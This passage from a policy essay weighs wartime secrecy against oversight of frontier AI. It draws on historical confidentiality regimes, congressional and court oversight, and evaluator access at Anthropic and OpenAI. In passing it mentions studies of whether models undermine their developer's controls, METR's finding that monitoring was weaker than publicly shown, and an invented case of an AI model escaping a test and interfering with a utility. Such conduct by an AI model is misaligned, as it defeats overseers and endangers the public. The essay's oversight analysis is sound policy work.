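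The Soviet navy was even more secretive and had several fatal reactor accidents, so secrecy alone does not explain the American record. In the American program, one office, Naval Reactors, is responsible for designing reactors, approving their operators and investigating problems. Its director serves an eight-year term, longer than most admirals stay in a job. Its representatives at shipyards report directly to headquarters, so a local commander cannot easily hide problems. Examiners test each crew regularly and can stop it from operating its reactor until it improves. Outsiders with security clearances, including the NRC's reactor safety advisers, have also reviewed designs.

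The Navy has learned from secret accident investigations too. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy kept most of the inquiry secret but introduced strict checks on hulls and piping under a program called SUBSAFE. It has not lost a submarine certified under that program. But the families had to wait until 2020 for the Navy to begin releasing the main records, after a retired submarine captain sued.

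Naval Reactors also requested the secrecy that led to the Erwin policy. An organization can be strict about safety and still ask for more secrecy than it needs, because most of the harm from that secrecy falls on the public.

### What made confidentiality work

| Case | Who outside the organization could see the details | How others learned | Who could force changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erwin | The NRC and Tennessee officials | Mostly through the NRC until 2007 | The NRC |
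| *Reynolds* | Nobody, including the judges | Within the Air Force | The Air Force; the Supreme Court overturned the widows' judgment |
| 1947 instruction | Almost nobody | Safety procedures based on secret results | The AEC itself |
| Grid penalties | NERC and FERC | General audit lessons | NERC and FERC |
| Aviation reports | NASA | Public database and warnings | The FAA |
| Nuclear plant reviews | INPO and the NRC | INPO notices to every plant | The NRC, insurers and other companies' executives |
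| Navy reactors | Some cleared reviewers and members of Congress | Orders from Naval Reactors | Naval Reactors |

The successful systems sent bad news to someone with a reason to act on it and did not depend on the local manager it might embarrass. They had a routine way to turn one failure into a warning for everyone with similar equipment, and someone could punish people who ignored the warning. Aviation separates these jobs most clearly, with NASA collecting reports and the FAA enforcing the rules.

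These features do not fully explain the difference between success and failure, since Erwin and the grid had strong regulators too. At Erwin, secrecy harmed the repair much less than it harmed the public's ability to judge it. The Air Force also had its own accident report, and doctors used the plutonium results. Residents, widows and patients lost the most. They had no official role in fixing the problem, but they had rights that depended on knowing about it.

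Before Flight 514 and Three Mile Island, people who knew of earlier mistakes failed to pass on warnings that no secrecy law stopped them from sharing. The freedom to share a warning therefore does not guarantee that it reaches the right people. A confidential system with a duty to warn others can do better, but it still needs a separate way to inform people harmed by a failure.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

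The Erwin case is a good analogy for an AI developer that sells both civilian and military versions of a model. Officials might restrict all of the developer's safety records because separating the civilian ones from the military ones takes time. The harm could be greater than at Erwin, because the United States has no AI regulator with the NRC's power to inspect a company and stop its work.

*Reynolds* applies directly to AI because the privilege can arise in any federal lawsuit involving military secrets. If an AI system built for the Pentagon injured someone, the government could ask the court to exclude the test records, even if the victim had sued only the developer. Fisher (2007) criticizes judges for accepting such claims automatically when the government has an interest in the result. A judge in an AI case could at least read the records privately and ask whether a redacted version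 would be enough.

The 1947 instruction is more useful as evidence of the motives for secrecy than as a guide to current law. Officials are not allowed to classify an AI failure to prevent embarrassment, but companies can use broad confidentiality agreements for that purpose unless another law forbids it. The risk of such concealment is greatest when the agency that deployed a faulty system also decides whether its failures are secret.

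Incident reporting for the power grid resembles reporting under the state laws that let AI developers report serious incidents confidentially. But many AI customers could switch to a competitor, while most households cannot choose another power grid. Publishing a developer's name would therefore put more pressure on it to improve than publishing a utility's name would, but it would also give the developer more reason to resist reporting.

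A reporting system like aviation's would suit AI company employees and outside testers better than it would suit the companies. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a developer's name from a report might not hide its identity. The FAA can also encourage pilots to report by offering to waive a penalty, but most AI failures carry no penalty under current law, so the same offer would give AI companies little reason to report.

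INPO is a closer match in size. Nuclear companies understood that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and AI developers may come to feel the same way. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly did not compete for customers, while AI developers compete intensely and might not trust a rival's engineers to inspect their work. An AI version without a regulator to back it could also repeat INPO's early experience at Peach Bottom.

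The Navy's record is the weakest guide to private AI development. One office controls fairly few designs, and engineers understand the physics well. Frontier models change every few months, and developers often cannot explain why a model fails. The record would be a better guide for a government laboratory that built and operated its own models, provided its safety staff could stop a project.

### What a list of exposed secrets leaves out

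A report to Congress, a declassified file, an official investigation or a determined campaigner revealed each of the four failures. Secrets that protected people from an enemy are less likely to attract attention, so counting only famous cases would make secrecy look worse than it is.

This effect can be large. Suppose officials make 100 secrecy decisions, of which 10 hide failures and 90 protect legitimate secrets. If half of the hidden failures become public controversies but only 5% of the legitimate secrets do, the public will hear about 5 bad decisions and 4.5 good ones on average. Bad decisions would then make up more than half of the cases the public knows about, but only a tenth of all the decisions.

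The bias can also work the other way, because a failure that stays hidden is never counted. In late 1993, congressional auditors counted 13 secret releases of radiation into the environment. ACHRE reported that federal agencies later searched their own records and found far more. After officials declassified chemical weapons tests on service members, the National Academies asked how many other studies were still secret and whether their subjects were missing medical care.

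The successes are a selected group too. NASA's system is well known because it lasted, while few people remember the FAA's earlier program. These cases therefore cannot show how often secrecy hides failure, but they help show how it does so and what a judge or legislator could check before a scandal.

### Warning signs

| Sign that secrecy may be hiding failure | Where it appeared | What to ask for |
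|---|---|---|
| The stated reason includes lawsuits, embarrassment or public reaction | 1947 instruction | A specific harm that an enemy could cause with the information |
| The secrecy rule is itself secret | Erwin, 1947 instruction | A public version of the rule |
| Officials withhold whole files or categories | Erwin, grid penalties | A redacted copy, or the reason for withholding each part |
| The organization that may be at fault decides what to withhold | *Reynolds*, 1947 instruction | A decision by someone with no stake in the result |
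| Nobody independent has compared the claim with the document | *Reynolds* | A private reading by a judge or cleared reviewer |
| People lose a right because they cannot see a notice | Erwin | A public notice, and more time to respond |
| Secrecy continues after the weakness is fixed | Grid penalties | A review date or a date for release |

The first sign is the strongest because it concerns motive. A memo recommending secrecy to avoid a lawsuit is good evidence of misuse, even if it also contains real secrets. Losing a right because officials hid a notice is nearly as serious, since they can usually announce that a right exists without publishing sensitive details.

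Several of the other signs also appear in systems that work. INPO withholds entire reviews, and the Navy investigates its own accidents. A judge should not treat either practice as proof of a cover-up, but can reasonably ask for more evidence when several signs occur together. The White House's framework for reviewing AI models shows at least two, secret rules and wholesale withholding. These don't prove that the framework hides a failure, but they are good reasons for someone independent to read it.

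## Oversight behind closed doors, and ending the secrecy

Even when the public cannot see information about frontier AI, someone outside the developer and the responsible agency can check it. Congress has set up such closed oversight for nuclear weapons, spying and wiretaps. It has worked best when the overseers could read the original records and had power over the people who wrote them. The outsiders who now work inside AI companies can read some of the records but have very little power.

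### Committees, inspectors general and secret courts

Congress oversaw secret work most closely through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it created in 1946 with nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could hold secret hearings and write bills. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. The committee sent President Kennedy a secret report, and in 1962 he ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

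The committee was less reliable as a critic of the nuclear industry because it also wanted the industry to grow. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

No committee has a similar role for AI. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified about AI agent incidents to a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The intelligence committees could demand the NSA's classified model assessments, since members of Congress need no security clearance, although their staff do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a pending bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

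A committee that finds something wrong may struggle to tell the public. In 2012, the Senate Intelligence Committee finished a 6,700-page report on the CIA's torture of prisoners. The public got a summary of about 500 pages two years later, after months of argument over redactions, and the full report is still classified.

Inspectors general can read an agency's files without asking a company for permission. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which a secret court had approved. But some agency heads can block an investigation on national security grounds if they tell Congress, and a President can fire an inspector general. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did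 not reinstate them.

The secret court in the Page case was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only from the government. It rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though its presiding judge said in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially during review. From 2006 it repeatedly let the NSA collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which had heard both sides, ruled that the law did not authorize the program.

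That year Congress told the secret court to appoint outside advocates in important new cases, unless it found an appointment inappropriate. In 2018 these advocates argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were too loose. The court agreed, and the FBI had to start recording its reasons for some searches. In AI cases, an advocate could likewise argue for publication when a developer does not want to fight the government.

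Scientists with security clearances can also turn secret evidence into useful public findings. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic advisers, studied classified data on aging plutonium in nuclear weapons. It reported in a public summary that most types of plutonium core would last at least a century, well beyond earlier estimates. Members of Congress could then question plans for a new plutonium factory without seeing weapon designs.

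The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests something similar for AI. The NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The proposal would have federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department and might hesitate to criticize it.

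### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to many of its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

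OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16, with narrower access:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask it to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently.
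- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that an unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
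- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher, Sydney Von Arx, who objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

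The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter a great deal in a war. A developer might use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or give it only to the military. Transluce could find a serious fault in such a model and tell OpenAI's board, but not the public.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is right, since METR lacks the legal powers of a bank examiner. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid.

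### What readers lose through redaction

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers did this work for METR before it had employee-like access, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

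Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. Readers still could not see the examples, so they had to trust METR's judgment of them. Anyone who read only Anthropic's public report would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring.

More was removed from METR's next assessment, in November, which concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence.

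One difference between the public and private reports did come out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the most likely figure just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the uncertainty. In a companion review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

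These were commercial redactions in peacetime. In a war, an agency might want further cuts and might also forbid METR to say that anything was missing. Readers could then see a conclusion with little published support and wrongly assume that METR had been free to explain it.

### Which checks would survive classification

Classification would not automatically end METR's work at Anthropic, because it would not normally cover the company's private research. But evaluators would need clearances to see any classified work, such as a military version of a model. METR has six confidentiality levels of its own, and at the strictest level researchers refer to unreleased models by codenames (METR 2026). These rules reduce leaks, but they do not give anyone a legal right to see classified information.

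Only American citizens can get a full clearance. Foreigners can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret information. An evaluation group might also have to explain its foreign connections. METR, for example, works with the British government's AI Security Institute and advises the EU's AI Office, according to its website. Because the clearance process can take months, a developer could ask the government to clear a few evaluators before a war.

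The British institute's access is already in doubt. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which went on sale on September 22. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the institute may lose its chance to find faults before a model's release, even if it gets access later.

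| Check | Who takes part | Needs the company's consent? | If officials classify the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Members and cleared staff | No, because they can issue subpoenas | Continues |
| Inspectors general | Cleared federal employees | Not for an agency's own files | Continues, unless the agency's head blocks it |
| Federally funded research centers | Cleared staff | Yes, unless a law or contract requires access | Continues |
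| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Private staff, some possibly foreign or without clearances | Yes | Stops for the classified part until staff are cleared |
| UK AI Security Institute | Foreign officials | Yes, and in practice Washington's too | Stops unless Washington shares the information |
| Courts | Judges, who need no clearance, and cleared lawyers | No | Continues, but the judge may hear only one side |

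The checks most likely to survive therefore do little to inform the public now. The private evaluators publish far more, but they can lose access if a company withdraws its consent or an agency refuses them a clearance.

### How secrets expire, and how they don't

Under the classification order, officials set an end date for each ordinary secret. As a backstop, records of permanent historical value are normally declassified automatically at the end of the year they turn 25, though agencies can get exemptions. After President Clinton introduced automatic declassification in 1995, releases rose from about 12 million pages a year to about 200 million. Anyone can request an earlier review and appeal a refusal to a panel of agencies, but the process can take years.

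A 25-year limit on secrecy would be too long for a training method that rivals could find in three months. Officials could instead use the order's option to end secrecy when a chosen event occurs, such as any company releasing a model that performs as well as the one trained with the secret method.

The secrecy of Restricted Data has no automatic end date because the Atomic Energy Act requires officials to decide that the data is safe to release before it can be released. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission's five members had to find that publication would not harm national security. Quist explains that this was hard to conclude because almost any scientific fact might help an adversary a little. In 1998 Congress made agencies search old files more carefully for Restricted Data, which slowed the release of other records too.

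Release could still be quick when scientists ran it. In 1946 an expert reviewer and the director of the organization that had produced a document both had to examine it, and a senior scientist settled disagreements. At first the Army released only what its guide expressly listed as unclassified, but after scientists objected, it let the reviewers use their judgment. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Reviewing AI research would require people with similar expertise, but many of the best candidates work for developers that would benefit from keeping a competitor's method secret.

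Regular renewal has achieved less. Agencies review secrecy orders on inventions every year and nearly always keep them in force. From fiscal year 2020 through 2025, about one order in 330 ended each year on average. Some of these inventions may still be dangerous, but the agency that asked for the order also decides whether to renew it, and nobody outside the agency checks its reasons against the invention.

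A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Sedition Act of 1798, which punished false and malicious criticism of the government, expired in 1801 because Congress did not renew it. The law behind the NSA's phone records program also had a sunset clause, but Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know how the NSA was using it. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, and at the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. A sunset clause on wartime AI secrecy would need a public account of how officials had used the law. Otherwise Congress might simply renew the law, or let it lapse by accident, as it has done with the 2015 Act on cyber threats.

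### A checklist for a wartime rule

A legislator drafting a secrecy rule, or a judge reviewing one, can look for six things:

1. **Named categories.** The rule should list what is secret, such as working attacks or instructions for reproducing a training method, and leave everything else free. The list would give an enemy some idea of what the government values, and it might not cover a new danger until officials changed it. Intelligence agencies would probably prefer a broader standard for that reason. But export rules have published technical thresholds for decades while officials kept their assessment methods secret, as De Mooy points out.

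2. **A written reason.** The official who imposes secrecy should describe the specific harm that an enemy could do with the information. This costs almost nothing in security, because the explanation can itself be classified. Government lawyers may object that it gives a judge something to test, which is much of its value.

3. **An independent reader.** Someone with no stake in the result should compare the reason with the full document within days. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but dozens of people at a developer may already know the secret. Agencies would resist losing control, and companies would worry about trade secrets. An inspector general's office could do this if it had technical staff, or a research center could do it if the agency under review did not control its funding.

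4. **A public minimum.** The public should learn that an incident occurred, how serious it was and whether anyone has fixed the cause. In the invented Ohio case, a notice could say that an AI model had escaped a test and interfered with a utility, that nobody was hurt and that staff had restored the affected system. That would reveal nothing about the alarm, and it would make people less likely to blame the enemy. The highest cost comes when a weakness has no fix, because the notice tells an enemy to look for it. Officials could delay that notice for a short fixed period while privately warning the people at risk. Military commanders would object to admitting weakness, and developers would object to the bad publicity. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on the government's reviews of AI models, and a duty to tell Congress or an inspector general if an agency fails to report.

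5. **An expiry date.** Six months would be a reasonable first limit for a training method, given how quickly rivals have caught up. Details of an attack could stay secret until people had fixed the weakness, with a review every 90 days. To renew the secrecy, a different official should have to give a new reason. The security cost is that a useful secret might come out because an overworked office missed a deadline. Agencies would object to the extra work, especially in wartime, but the work would also discourage them from classifying things that don't matter.

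6. **A route of appeal.** The FBI's national security letters, which demand customer records from phone and internet companies, offer a model. They usually forbid the company to mention the demand. If the company objects, the government has 30 days to ask a court to keep the ban in place. The same procedure for AI would cost little in security, because the developer would stay silent while a judge read the evidence in private. The Justice Department might want more time and more deference. A developer that depends on federal contracts might never object, so an employee, an outside evaluator or a court-appointed advocate should be able to start the appeal too.
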